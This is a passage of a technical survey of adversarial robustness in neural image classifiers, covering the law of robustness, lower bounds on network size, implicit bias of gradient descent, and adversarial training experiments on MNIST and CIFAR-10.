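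For MNIST, nd is 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million. For CIFAR-10, it is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A network with fewer than nd parameters can still be robust at a smaller radius. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, networks with about 200,000 parameters reached a robust accuracy of roughly 90% on MNIST. With p = 200,000, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of about 15, which allows the output to go from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.13 times the typical length of an image.

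Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with an effective dimension, because real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 for MNIST would give a requirement of about 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they estimate 10 to 100 billion. The networks that researchers had trained for robustness on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion. They suggest that robust ImageNet models may not have existed yet simply because the networks were too small, but call this discussion "highly speculative".

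### What the law assumes

The law's most restrictive assumption is that the function fits noise. If the labels follow a smooth rule exactly, a small network might be able to compute that rule without nd parameters. Even with noisy labels, Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training before the network fits the noise avoids the law's conclusion. The law does not apply to a network that learns the right rule and ignores a few mislabelled training images. It therefore limits smooth memorization of noisy data rather than robust classification in general.

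The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, a strong form of concentration that holds for points on a high-dimensional sphere and for normal distributions. They can also come from a mixture of such distributions, such as one for each class. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes this assumption, but for general bounded inputs the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is only about √(n/p), without the factor d.

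*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) shows that the original law holds under a weaker form of concentration if the parameters do not outnumber the examples by too much. With more parameters, the bound weakens, and it requires only about n√d parameters to keep the Lipschitz constant bounded. For CIFAR-10, that would be 2.8 million instead of 154 million. Peter also proves that this weakening is unavoidable for some distributions when the parameters vastly outnumber the examples. The number of parameters a smooth network needs therefore depends heavily on how the inputs are distributed, which nobody knows for photographs.

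The law also requires weights of limited size, and Bubeck and Sellke prove that it can fail without this limit when a network has two hidden layers. Shmalo proves that for networks with one hidden layer, the law holds up to a logarithmic factor with weights of any size, if the activation is ReLU or another piecewise-linear function and the inputs are normally distributed or uniform on a sphere. The law uses the Euclidean norm, while most image benchmarks use the maximum norm. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a similar law holds for the maximum norm.

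Even where the assumptions hold, having nd parameters is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, because a network of any size can still have narrow spikes in its output. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on networks with random hidden weights, where only the output weights are trained. These networks stay fragile however many parameters they have.

### Smoothness and robust generalization

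A function can fit its training data smoothly and still do badly on new data. Bubeck and Sellke call the relationship between the law of robustness and robust generalization a "fantastic open problem", and More, Das and colleagues (2026) prove a first connection in *Does Order Matter*. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant L has a mean squared error of E on the training data. An attacker who moves an input by at most ε can change the output by at most Lε, so the mean squared error under attack is at most (√E + Lε)². On new data, no function can have an error below the variance of the noise, which is unpredictable.

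With a noise variance of 0.25, E = 0.09, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the error under attack is at most 0.16 on the training data but at least 0.25 on new data. A network that fits the noise smoothly must therefore be less robust on new data than on its training data.

More and colleagues use this gap to derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for arbitrary data distributions. The bound grows like n^(1/d), just as it does without an attacker. This is a very weak requirement for images, because n^(1/d) is only about 1.0035 when n = 50,000 and d = 3,072. For functions with small errors, the bound also depends on the size of the perturbations. But the analysis covers all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, whatever their number of parameters, so it does not show how large a network must be to resist attacks on new data.

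### Tasks with an easy but fragile answer

Li and colleagues, who study the network size needed on the whole distribution, first show that about Nd nonzero weights are enough to fit N training points robustly at any radius below r/2. (Kim and colleagues' figures can be larger because they also count weights equal to zero.) When a network must classify entire classes, some separated pairs require exponentially large networks even for ordinary accuracy, because the boundary between them can be extremely irregular. Photographs are evidently not like this, since networks of practical size classify them accurately. A lower bound relevant to adversarial examples should therefore concern tasks where ordinary accuracy is easy but robustness is hard.

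Nakkiran had already constructed such tasks in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019). In the simpler one, the label y is +1 or −1, and each input equals y with probability 51% and −y otherwise. With 100,000 inputs, their sum averages 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who can change each input by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier can make the robust error rate small, however many inputs there are.

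Rounding each input to 1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack completely. A hidden layer can do this with two ReLU units per input:

ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 1

This equals 1 whenever x is at least 0.5 and −1 whenever x is at most −0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that a network with a hidden layer can represent a robust classifier where a linear model cannot, and this task is a clear example. It differs from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in practice may likewise come from the structure of current classifiers.

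In the second task, a robust classifier exists but can be exponentially more complex than an ordinary one. The inputs include n random bits, and the label is a function g of those bits. One further input equals ε if the label is 1 and 0 if it is 0. A classifier that reads only this input has perfect ordinary accuracy, but an attacker who can change each input by ε can erase the signal, and the classifier then has to compute g. If g is a random function of 100 bits, computing it requires a table of 2¹⁰⁰ entries with no pattern. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to appear in nature, but notes that the argument only requires g to be too hard for the networks currently in use.

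*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that networks that only minimize training error will favour simple, easy-to-fit features over complex, robust ones.

### Exponential lower bounds

Li and colleagues give a geometric version of the same idea. They place points on a grid in all coordinates except the last, and label each point essentially at random. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below it for the other. A plane separates the classes perfectly, but a tiny perturbation moves any point onto the plane. A robust network therefore has to encode the label of every position on the grid.

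With r = 0.1 there are five positions per coordinate, so images with 784 pixels give 5⁷⁸³ points. By a VC dimension argument, any network with fewer than about 5^(783/6) (roughly 10⁹¹) parameters has a robust error rate above a fixed constant on some version of this task. The result holds for attacks of any size, because one can place the points closer to the plane. It also covers other models whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

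The theorem shows that separation between the classes, even with a simple accurate classifier, does not guarantee a robust network of feasible size. A larger network would not be enough to learn robustness in the theorem's task either, because any feasible training set would reveal almost none of the coin flips. The theorem is much less informative about photographs, whose labels are not arbitrary in this way. People recognize photographs robustly with brains that have far fewer than 10⁹¹ connections, so human vision is also evidence that a robust classifier of feasible size exists.

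Real images may also lie close to a surface with only k dimensions, where k is much smaller than the number of pixels, d. For MNIST, Li and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10. They prove upper and lower bounds showing that the necessary network size is then exponential in roughly k instead of d. Neither bound is useful for MNIST. With k = 10, d = 784 and r = 0.1, the lower bound is less than one parameter, while the upper bound has an exponent on the order of k log d, or about 67, which makes it far too large to be practical. The upper bound also covers only perturbations that stay on the surface. Most adversarial perturbations add patterns that no natural image contains, so a network could satisfy this theorem and still be easy to fool.

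Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy drops on new data because practical networks have limited expressive power, rather than because existing algorithms are at fault. Their proofs show that this can happen on tasks they constructed, but showing that it happens for photographs would require evidence that robust image classification resembles those tasks.

### A theorem about networks of fixed size

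In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić make the stronger claim that their mathematics explains why deep learning produces unstable classifiers in practice. Their Theorem 2.2 also relies on an input that reveals the answer.

In one version of the construction, the first coordinate takes the values 1/1.5, 1/2.5, 1/3.5 and so on, which get closer together as they approach zero. The correct label depends only on this coordinate and alternates between 0 and 1 from each value to the next. The second coordinate also encodes the label. It equals 0 when the label is 0 and a tiny number δ when the label is 1, so dividing it by δ gives the right answer for every example. If an attacker removes the δ, the network has to use the first coordinate.

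Along any line through the input space, a ReLU network's output is piecewise linear. A network with hidden layers of N₁, N₂, … units has at most (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)… linear pieces along the line, and on each piece the output can cross the threshold between the labels at most once. If the labels in the data alternate along the line many more times than there are pieces, every network of that size misclassifies some of the perturbed examples.

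The order of choices in the theorem is important. The labelling rule comes first, then the limit ε on the perturbations, and then a distribution of inputs that depends on ε. Only after that does one choose the sizes of the layers and a number q of failures. Finally, one draws enough training and test examples, where "enough" is at least a constant C times

(q (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…)^(3/2)

A further minimum depends on how small the probability of an exception should be. With high probability, some network with the chosen layer sizes then labels all the examples correctly, but every such network makes a mistake within ε of at least q of them. A network with different layer sizes is correct on all the examples and in a small region around each. So any given network size is too small for some amount of data, although a large enough network exists for any amount.

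Nothing in the argument about failures involves training. Counting the straight pieces limits every choice of weights, including the best one. Algorithms fail to find the stable network here because they search only among networks of the chosen size, and none of those is stable. A perfect optimizer would fail too, while a larger network would remove the obstacle. (A separate theorem in the paper concerns whether algorithms can compute networks that do exist.)

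Bastounis and colleagues conclude that adversarial training and more data cannot solve the problem within the standard framework, because that framework fixes the architecture in advance. But researchers can choose a larger network when they have more data, and often do. The theorem would explain failures in practice only if real networks were too small for their datasets in the way it describes, and its bounds give no reason to think they are. The conditions in the proof make C about 4 million. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, the theorem requires about 4 billion examples to guarantee a single failure. With two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it requires about 4 × 10¹⁵. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, and standard networks can fail on all the test images under attack.

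The guarantee is probably much weaker than what actually holds for the constructed distribution. Even so, a network with 100 hidden units can label about the first hundred points using only the first coordinate, and the remaining points have only about a tenth of the probability. Most examples would therefore be safe from an attack that erases the second coordinate.

The stable network in the theorem is not robust in a practical sense either. With 4 billion examples, the theorem guarantees only that it resists perturbations smaller than 10⁻⁶⁰, whereas brightness in an ordinary image file changes in steps of 1/255. The theorem therefore proves the contrast between fragile networks and a stable one only for perturbations far too small to represent in an image.

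The theorem supports the conclusion that if finer distinctions keep appearing in a task as the data grow, no network of fixed size can remain robust on all of them. It does not explain why image classifiers fail.

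## Theorems about what training finds

Even if a robust network of practical size exists, training may not find it. The training data may not contain enough information to identify it, the search may take too much computation, or gradient descent may converge to a fragile network that fits the data equally well. Theorists have proved that each can happen and have found conditions under which it does not.

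### White's consistency results

Hornik and colleagues saw their approximation theorem as a basis for proving that networks can learn. They pointed to work by their co-author Halbert White that used a statistical technique called the method of sieves. A sieve is a sequence of families of networks, with the families getting larger as the number of training examples grows. For each sample size, the method picks the network in the corresponding family with the smallest squared error on the training data.

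The error on new data has two sources. Even the best network in the family differs from the target function, and chance features of the sample lead one to choose a different network. A larger family reduces the first error and increases the second. White proved that both errors go to zero if the number of hidden units grows slowly enough compared with the number of examples, a property statisticians call consistency. Barron later showed how fast the error falls for targets that meet a smoothness condition. Similar theorems now cover very large networks trained by gradient descent.

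All of these results measure squared error averaged over inputs from the training distribution. This average can fall as the sample grows because the spikes of error near every input get thinner, even if an attacker can reach them as easily as before.

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, prove that this happens with a real learning method. They use an estimator that Haas and colleagues designed to fit noisy data exactly and still be consistent. It passes through each noisy training value with a very thin spike, so the average error goes to zero. But an attacker can move an input to whichever training point within reach has the largest noise. If 1,000 training points are within reach, the largest noise is typically about 3.2 standard deviations. The squared error under attack therefore grows without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of the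 number of points within reach.

Consistency would cover perturbed inputs if the networks stayed smooth, but in high dimension the average error would have to be extremely small. Suppose the network and the target both have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the maximum norm and differ by 0.5 at some point. Their difference changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so they differ by at least 0.25 everywhere within 0.125 of that point. If the inputs are spread evenly over the d-dimensional unit cube and the point is at least 0.125 from the cube's boundary, this region contains a fraction 0.25ᵈ of them. The mean squared error is then at least 0.0625 × 0.25ᵈ. In two dimensions this bound is about 0.004, so a smaller error rules out such a mistake. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the bound is about 10⁻⁴⁷³.

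White's results therefore connect approximation to learning in the ordinary sense, but they don't show that networks can learn robustness.

### How many examples robustness takes

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many examples are needed for ordinary accuracy and for robust accuracy. In its main model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates. The learner does not know the vector θ, which has length √d.

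Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 6, and every entry of θ is 1 or −1. The learner can form the weight vector w = yx from a single example (x, y) and classify new inputs by the sign of w · x. For a new example, w · x multiplied by the correct label averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the classifier is 99.7% accurate after seeing one example.

An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the magnitudes of the weights. That sum is about 48,500, mostly because of the noise in the one training example, so the attack lowers the score by about 12,100. The average score is then −2,100, and robust accuracy is about 28%.

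A robust classifier exists for this task. If the learner knew θ and used it as the weight vector, the same attack would lower the average score only from 10,000 to 7,500, and the score's standard deviation would be just 600. Averaging yx over several examples brings the weights closer to θ, and five examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy.

The gap between one example and five is small, but it widens with the dimension. When the dimension d is 100 million and σ = 60, one example gives an ordinary accuracy of 99.7%, while a robust accuracy of 99% requires roughly 170 examples. In general, if σ is proportional to the fourth root of d, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, and averaging achieves robust accuracy with about ε²√d examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can achieve robust accuracy with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples.

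The lower bound holds because a few examples give little information about each coordinate of θ. Suppose θ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of each coordinate is typically only about √n/σ in size. If all of these estimates are smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. The remainder of θ is equally likely to have either sign, so a perturbed input contains no information about its label. The logarithm appears in the bound because even the largest of the d estimates has to be below ε.

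It is hard to tell how much this matters for photographs. The factor √d is only about 55 for CIFAR-10, and the bound multiplies it by ε² and an unknown constant. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that real images may be less noisy than the model's data, and that an algorithm could do better with prior knowledge about θ, some of which is already built into convolutional networks.

They found the predicted pattern when they trained networks on subsets of three image datasets. Reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more images than reaching it without an attack. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

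The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on how the data is distributed. In a second model, every input value is 1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's simpler task. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but if input values are first rounded to 1 or −1, a single example is enough for robust accuracy against any perturbation smaller than 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images that networks needed to become robust. The layer added no capacity, since the original network could have learned the same filters, but it built in knowledge that training would otherwise have had to extract from more data. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

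The extra examples do not all need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) studies the same two-class model. In the example with 100 million inputs, the classifier built from one labelled example correctly classifies about 99.7% of other examples. It can label a few hundred unlabelled examples, which the learner then averages as if those labels were correct. The few wrong labels barely affect the average. Carmon and colleagues prove that this procedure achieves high robust accuracy with no more labels than ordinary learning needs. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues therefore does not apply to labels when unlabelled examples are available. The method needs a classifier that is already accurate on unperturbed inputs, but this is usually easier to train than a robust one.

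### Robust classifiers that are infeasible to learn

Learning a robust classifier may take too long even when there is enough data. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn first prove that for a broad class of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a modest number of examples is enough to find one, provided that the algorithm may run for an exponentially long time. They then construct a task where an accurate linear classifier is easy to learn and a robust classifier exists, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn a robust one. Statistical-query algorithms use only averages over the data, to limited precision, instead of individual examples. Gradient descent with large batches is roughly of this type.

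A variation on Nakkiran's second task shows how such a separation can arise. In that task, an attacker can erase the fragile signal that reveals the label, and the classifier must then compute a function g of the input bits. Suppose we replace the random g with a pseudorandom one, such as one output bit of a standard cipher with a secret 128-bit key. Computing a cipher takes only tens of thousands of logical operations, so a network of practical size can compute g.

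Each example rules out about half of the wrong keys, so 200 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. But the obvious way to find it is to try all 2¹²⁸ keys, about 3 × 10³⁸. If the cipher is secure, no efficient algorithm can use the examples to predict g better than chance. Ordinary accuracy remains easy because the fragile signal gives the answer directly. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), Bubeck, Lee and colleagues used a standard cryptographic assumption to prove a result of this kind for efficient algorithms in general.

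This rules out any general guarantee that training will find a robust network whenever a small one exists and the data are sufficient. It is much weaker evidence that robust networks are hard to find for photographs. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, prove a converse. Any task that has an efficient robust classifier but is hard to learn robustly can be used to build cryptographic tools. If image recognition were such a task, photographs of animals and vehicles could be used to build these tools, which seems unlikely. People's ability to recognize images doesn't show that robust recognition is easy to learn, because evolution did part of the learning.

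### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

Theorem 3.4 of *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* concerns networks that no algorithm can reliably compute, even with unlimited time. For given layer sizes, there are training sets for which some network of that size minimizes the training cost, but every algorithm, including randomized ones, can fail to compute that network's outputs on the training examples to within about 1/4. The probability of failure can be made as close to 1/2 as desired by choosing the training set. The algorithm can read each input to any finite number of digits, but it never receives the exact number.

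The training sets come from the same family as in the paper's theorem on networks of fixed size, where a tiny number δ in the second coordinate reveals the label. For any positive δ, some network of the given size fits every label by using that coordinate. If δ is 0, no network of that size fits them all, because the labels alternate too often along the first coordinate. An algorithm that has read a million zeros after the decimal point still can't tell whether δ is 0. The outputs of the best network in the two cases differ by about 1/2 on at least one example, so any single answer is wrong by at least about 1/4 in one of the cases, although an algorithm that guesses the case at random is right half the time.

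The paper uses Theorem 3.4 to criticize the universal approximation theorem for giving little insight into whether an algorithm can compute the networks whose existence it guarantees. That criticism is fair, but the difficulty in Theorem 3.4 has little to do with image classifiers. Pixel values in ordinary image files are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a computer can check directly whether one of them is zero. Theorem 3.4 also concerns networks that minimize an ordinary training cost, whether or not they are robust.

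### Which solution gradient descent chooses

Among the many networks that fit the training data equally well, gradient descent tends to end up at particular ones, a tendency known as implicit bias. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, describe this bias for a class of networks that includes ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Once the training loss is low enough, further training changes the weights in the direction of a solution to this problem:

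minimize the sum of the squared weights, subject to y f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example (x, y)

The weights approach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing their size, subject to the constraint that the network gives the correct label by a fixed margin. This point need not be the best solution overall.

Small weights might seem to favour smooth, robust functions, but they can do the opposite. Suppose there are 100 training examples with 10,000 inputs each, 50 in class A and 50 in class B. Every example has length 100, and any two are at right angles, which makes them about 141 apart. One network that fits them has just two hidden units:

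f(x) = ReLU(a · x) − ReLU(b · x)

Here a is the sum of the examples in A divided by 10,000, and b is the same for B. The output is 1 on every example in A and −1 on every example in B. We can perturb any example in A by subtracting 1% of every example in A and adding 1% of every example in B. This perturbation has length 10. It lowers a · x from 1 to 0.5 and raises b · x from 0 to 0.5, so the output becomes 0. A slightly larger perturbation reverses the label, and the same perturbation works for every example in A.

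A second network uses one hidden unit per example. For each example xᵢ with label yᵢ, it adds the term

2yᵢ ReLU(xᵢ · x/10,000 − 1/2)

Each unit is active near its own example and inactive near the others. A perturbation shorter than 50 can neither switch off the right unit nor switch on a wrong one, so this network is robust at five times the radius. But it needs much larger weights. When each unit's weights are balanced to minimise the total, the squared weights sum to about 200 for the robust network and 0.28 for the fragile one. The bias towards small weights therefore strongly favours combining many examples in each unit.

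*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that this happens in general for nearly orthogonal data. Suppose there are m training examples of length √d, with both classes well represented. Then every ReLU network with one hidden layer, of whatever width, is vulnerable to a perturbation of length about √(d/m) if it satisfies the first-order conditions. Yet some network with m hidden units fits the same data and resists perturbations of length proportional to √d. In the example above, √(d/m) is 10 and √d is 100.

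Near-orthogonality is a strict requirement. Randomly oriented examples satisfy it only if there are at most about √d of them, ignoring logarithmic factors, which for CIFAR-10 is about 55 images. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) relax the requirement in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data form k clusters, each with a single label, and only the cluster centres have to be nearly orthogonal, so there can be many more examples than clusters. They prove that standard training produces a network that classifies new examples accurately but is vulnerable to a perturbation of length about √(d/k). A network whose width is proportional to k could resist perturbations of length proportional to √d.

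In these settings, a robust network of modest size exists, and there are enough data for high ordinary accuracy. Standard training still does not find the robust network, and adding hidden units does not help. These theorems are therefore the clearest proof that representational capacity is not enough for training to produce robustness. They cover networks with one hidden layer, Euclidean perturbations and data with many nearly orthogonal clusters. The number of clusters matters because with only two, a perturbation of length √(d/2) is comparable to the inputs themselves, so the network would not be meaningfully fragile.

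The result also depends on the activation function. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the clustered data but raise the output of each ReLU to a power, with a suitable normalization. They show that standard training then gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust. In the example, the change comes from how much weight each solution needs. With ordinary ReLU units, one unit shared by the 50 examples of a class needs about a seventh of the total weight of 50 separate units. When the outputs are cubed, the shared unit responds so weakly to each example that it needs about seven times the total weight of the separate units. A network with one cubed unit per example is robust to every perturbation shorter than 70.7, half the distance between examples, and no classifier can do better.

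So if the architecture suits the data, standard training can find a robust network without adversarial examples. Knowing which architecture suits photographs would take a similar understanding of their structure, which nobody has.

### Very wide networks

Many theorems about training concern networks so wide that each weight hardly changes. The output then depends almost linearly on the changes in the weights, and training is equivalent to regression with a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Researchers call this lazy training.

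Because the weights stay close to their random starting values, the properties of random networks matter. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) find that the Lipschitz constant of a wide random ReLU network without biases, measured in the maximum norm, grows in proportion to the number of inputs d and only very slowly with depth. If the inputs have entries around 1, the output is typically about √d in size, so when d is large, a small change to every input can change the output by more than its own size. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Yunjuan Wang and colleagues (2022) prove that standard lazy training leaves networks vulnerable to an attack that takes a single gradient step.

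Hou and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion for a fixed number of inputs and a growing number of examples. They consider regression, where the network predicts a number from noisy data, and allow an attacker to move each input by a distance of up to r. If the target function has s derivatives in a suitable average sense, the best possible worst-case squared error under attack is of the order of

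r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

The first term is unavoidable because the target can change over a distance r. The second term goes to zero as the number of examples n grows. Hou and colleagues prove that a wide network with standard training achieves this rate if s is greater than d/2 and training stops at the right time. If training continues until the network fits the noise, the error under attack grows without limit, as it does for the spiky estimator.

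In their experiments, on data with one, five or ten inputs, the error under attack first fell and then rose as training went on. The theory is hard to apply to images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs. For CIFAR-10, the condition on s requires more than 1,536 derivatives. The result on overfitting assumes that the number of training points within the attacker's reach, roughly nrᵈ, keeps growing. With 784 inputs and r = 0.5, n would have to be about 2⁷⁸⁴ for that number to reach 1. The approximation by the kernel also improves slowly with width, and halving their bound on its error takes a network more than 4,000 times as wide.

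### When adversarial training converges

Standard training does not optimize for robustness, so its failures do not show that adversarial training will fail. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that adversarial training does not get stuck if the network is wide enough, even though every step changes both the network and the attack.

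Their theorem covers any attack algorithm. It considers all weights within a certain distance of the starting point, set by a number R, and the lowest worst-case training loss that any of these weights achieve. At some step, adversarial training reaches weights whose loss under the training attack is at most η above that value. For a ReLU network with H trained layers, the width has to be at least of the order of

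R⁹H¹⁶/η⁷

and also at least of the order of d². With R = 1, H = 5 and η = 0.1, the formula gives about 10¹⁸ units per layer, apart from an unknown constant.

The proof relies on wide networks being nearly linear in their weights. For any fixed set of perturbed examples, the loss is then almost a convex function of the weights, which makes it easy to minimize. The perturbed examples change at every step, but online learning theory limits how much worse gradient descent can do, averaged over a changing sequence of losses, than the best fixed choice of weights. No attack can push the loss of those fixed weights above their worst-case loss, so the average loss during training must come close to that value or fall below it.

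The theorem is useful only if some weights within the allowed distance are robust. For networks with one hidden layer, Gao and colleagues prove that such weights exist if R is large enough and the kernel can represent a function that fits the labels throughout the perturbation sets. Adversarial training then reaches a training loss close to zero under the attack it trains with. The width only has to be on the order of R⁴/η², but R may grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The researchers describe this part as qualitative guidance and believe that practical networks need much less width.

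The guarantee is also only as strong as the attack used in training. If the attack left every example unchanged, the theorem would describe standard training. A stronger attack could still succeed against the trained network, and Gao and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee extends to attacks not used in training.

Universal approximation also applies to attacks. In *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, Haldar and Song (2023) show that under suitable conditions the best attack is a piecewise smooth function of the input and its label, so a second network can approximate it as closely as desired. Adversarial training then becomes a game between an attacking network and a defending network, and Haldar and Song derive rates at which the loss under attack converges as the number of examples grows.

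### From training examples to new data

A low robust training loss means that the network resists the attack around the training examples, but it implies little about new ones. In Schmidt and colleagues' two-class model with 10,000 input dimensions, the classifier built from one example gives that example a score of about 370,000. The attack lowers the score by only about 12,100, so the classifier is extremely robust on its training data. New examples score 10,000 on average, so the same attack usually makes the classifier mislabel them. Better optimization would not help, because the training loss is already almost zero and the training data lack the information needed for robustness on new examples.

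According to Hou and colleagues, Fu and Wang (2025) show that prolonged adversarial training eventually makes NTK networks less robust. Gao and colleagues note that, in practice, larger networks improve robust training loss much more than robustness on new data.

### What adversarial training changes in the hidden layer

Lazy training leaves the hidden units nearly unchanged, whereas practical networks learn new features. Theorists therefore also study simple models in which they can track how each hidden unit changes. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) assume that each input is a combination of a few features from a large collection, plus noise, and that the label depends on which features are present. A ReLU network with one hidden layer learns to detect individual features, but during standard training its weights also pick up a small amount of many other features.

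Suppose there are 10,000 features of length 1, at right angles to one another, and each input contains ten of them. A hidden unit detects one feature with weight 1 but also responds to every other feature with weight 0.01. On an ordinary input, the extra weights contribute about 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, which does little harm. An attacker can add 0.003 of every feature, a perturbation of length only 0.3. The extra weights then contribute a further 10,000 × 0.003 × 0.01 = 0.3, three times as much as before. This is the same effect that the linear account of adversarial examples describes, but it occurs inside the hidden layer.

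Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training leaves the network vulnerable at some radius, and that adversarial training removes the unwanted mixtures and makes it robust at the same radius. An attack based on one gradient is enough during training, and the resulting network resists every perturbation of that size, including those the attack would not have found. They also prove that linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the corresponding NTK cannot be robust at this radius, however one trains them. For this model, the 2014 argument is right that the hidden layer provides capacity that a linear model lacks, and that adversarial training makes use of it.

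Two 2025 papers by Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li reach different conclusions under different assumptions. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, the data contain both robust and fragile features. Standard training mostly learns the fragile ones, and adversarial training strengthens the robust ones. In *On Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, the network learns the true feature only partly and then memorizes the noise in each training example. It ends up robust on the training data but only accurate, not robust, on new data. The outcome depends on whether the network can learn the robust features strongly enough before it starts to memorize.

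Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, analyse what happens when the network cannot represent some of the robust features. They study adversarial distillation, in which a student network trains on perturbed inputs to match the probabilities given by a robust teacher network. Each input in their model consists of several patches, one with a signal and the rest with noise. In a few training examples, the student cannot detect the signal.

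If the teacher is confident about an example that the student has no good way to learn, the student can match the teacher only by memorizing the noise in that example. The memorized noise eventually overwhelms the signal that the student did learn, and the student's robustness on new data collapses. If the teacher is uncertain, an uncertain student already matches it and has no need to memorize. A more robust teacher can therefore be worse for the student, because it is confident about such examples.

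Lee and Chung looked for such examples among the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six methods with ten random starting points each, and counted the images that all 60 misclassified under their procedure. There were 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, 5,217 for the larger ResNet-18, and 1,559 for a much larger wide residual network. Larger networks can learn many of these images, so the images themselves are not the whole problem.

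The theorem covers far fewer hard examples than these experiments found. It allows their number to grow only with the logarithm of the dimension, which is about 8 for CIFAR-10. It also assumes that the student's weights cannot respond to one of the signals, and it limits the training attack to the patch that contains the signal. The experiments suggest that something similar happens in real networks, but the proof does not show that real networks fail to detect particular features or that this is why the thousands of hard images are hard.

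## Experiments with adversarial training on images

### Handwritten digits in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried adversarial training on MNIST digits. They used maxout networks, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, and the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. Their starting network misclassified 0.94% of clean test digits with standard training and 0.84% with adversarial training.

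They then widened each layer from 240 units to 1,600. With standard training, the wider network overfit slightly and had a clean error of 1.14%. During adversarial training, its error on clean validation digits levelled off while its error on perturbed ones was still changing, so they used the error on perturbed digits to decide when to stop. Over five adversarial training runs, the clean error averaged 0.782%, about as low as any method at the time had reached without using the arrangement of the pixels.

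The effect on attacked digits was much larger. As controls, the researchers also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size.

| Training digits | Error on fast gradient sign examples |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 89.4% |
| Each pixel raised or lowered by ε at random | 86.2% |
| Each pixel changed by a random amount up to ε | 90.4% |
| Fast gradient sign examples | 17.9% |

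Training on random noise made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the direction of the perturbations. The adversarially trained network was still far from robust, and its wrong answers under attack had an average confidence of 81.4%. Perturbations computed on the original network caused errors on 19.6% of digits, slightly more than perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network. This is odd because an attacker who can see a network's weights should do better than one who cannot.

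Goodfellow and colleagues reported the error under attack only for the wider network, so the experiment does not show how much the extra units contributed. They tested the claim about capacity more directly by perturbing the final hidden layer, which is followed only by a linear layer. As they had expected, the network then underfit, meaning it fit even the training data poorly. They got their best results with hidden perturbations when they did not perturb that layer.

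This is weak support for the claim, because no figures were reported and a second effect makes the result harder to interpret. When hidden values had no upper limit, training made them very large. If a typical value grows from 1 to 100, a perturbation of 0.25 shrinks from 25% of the value to 0.25%, so it can have little effect even if the network has learned nothing about robustness.

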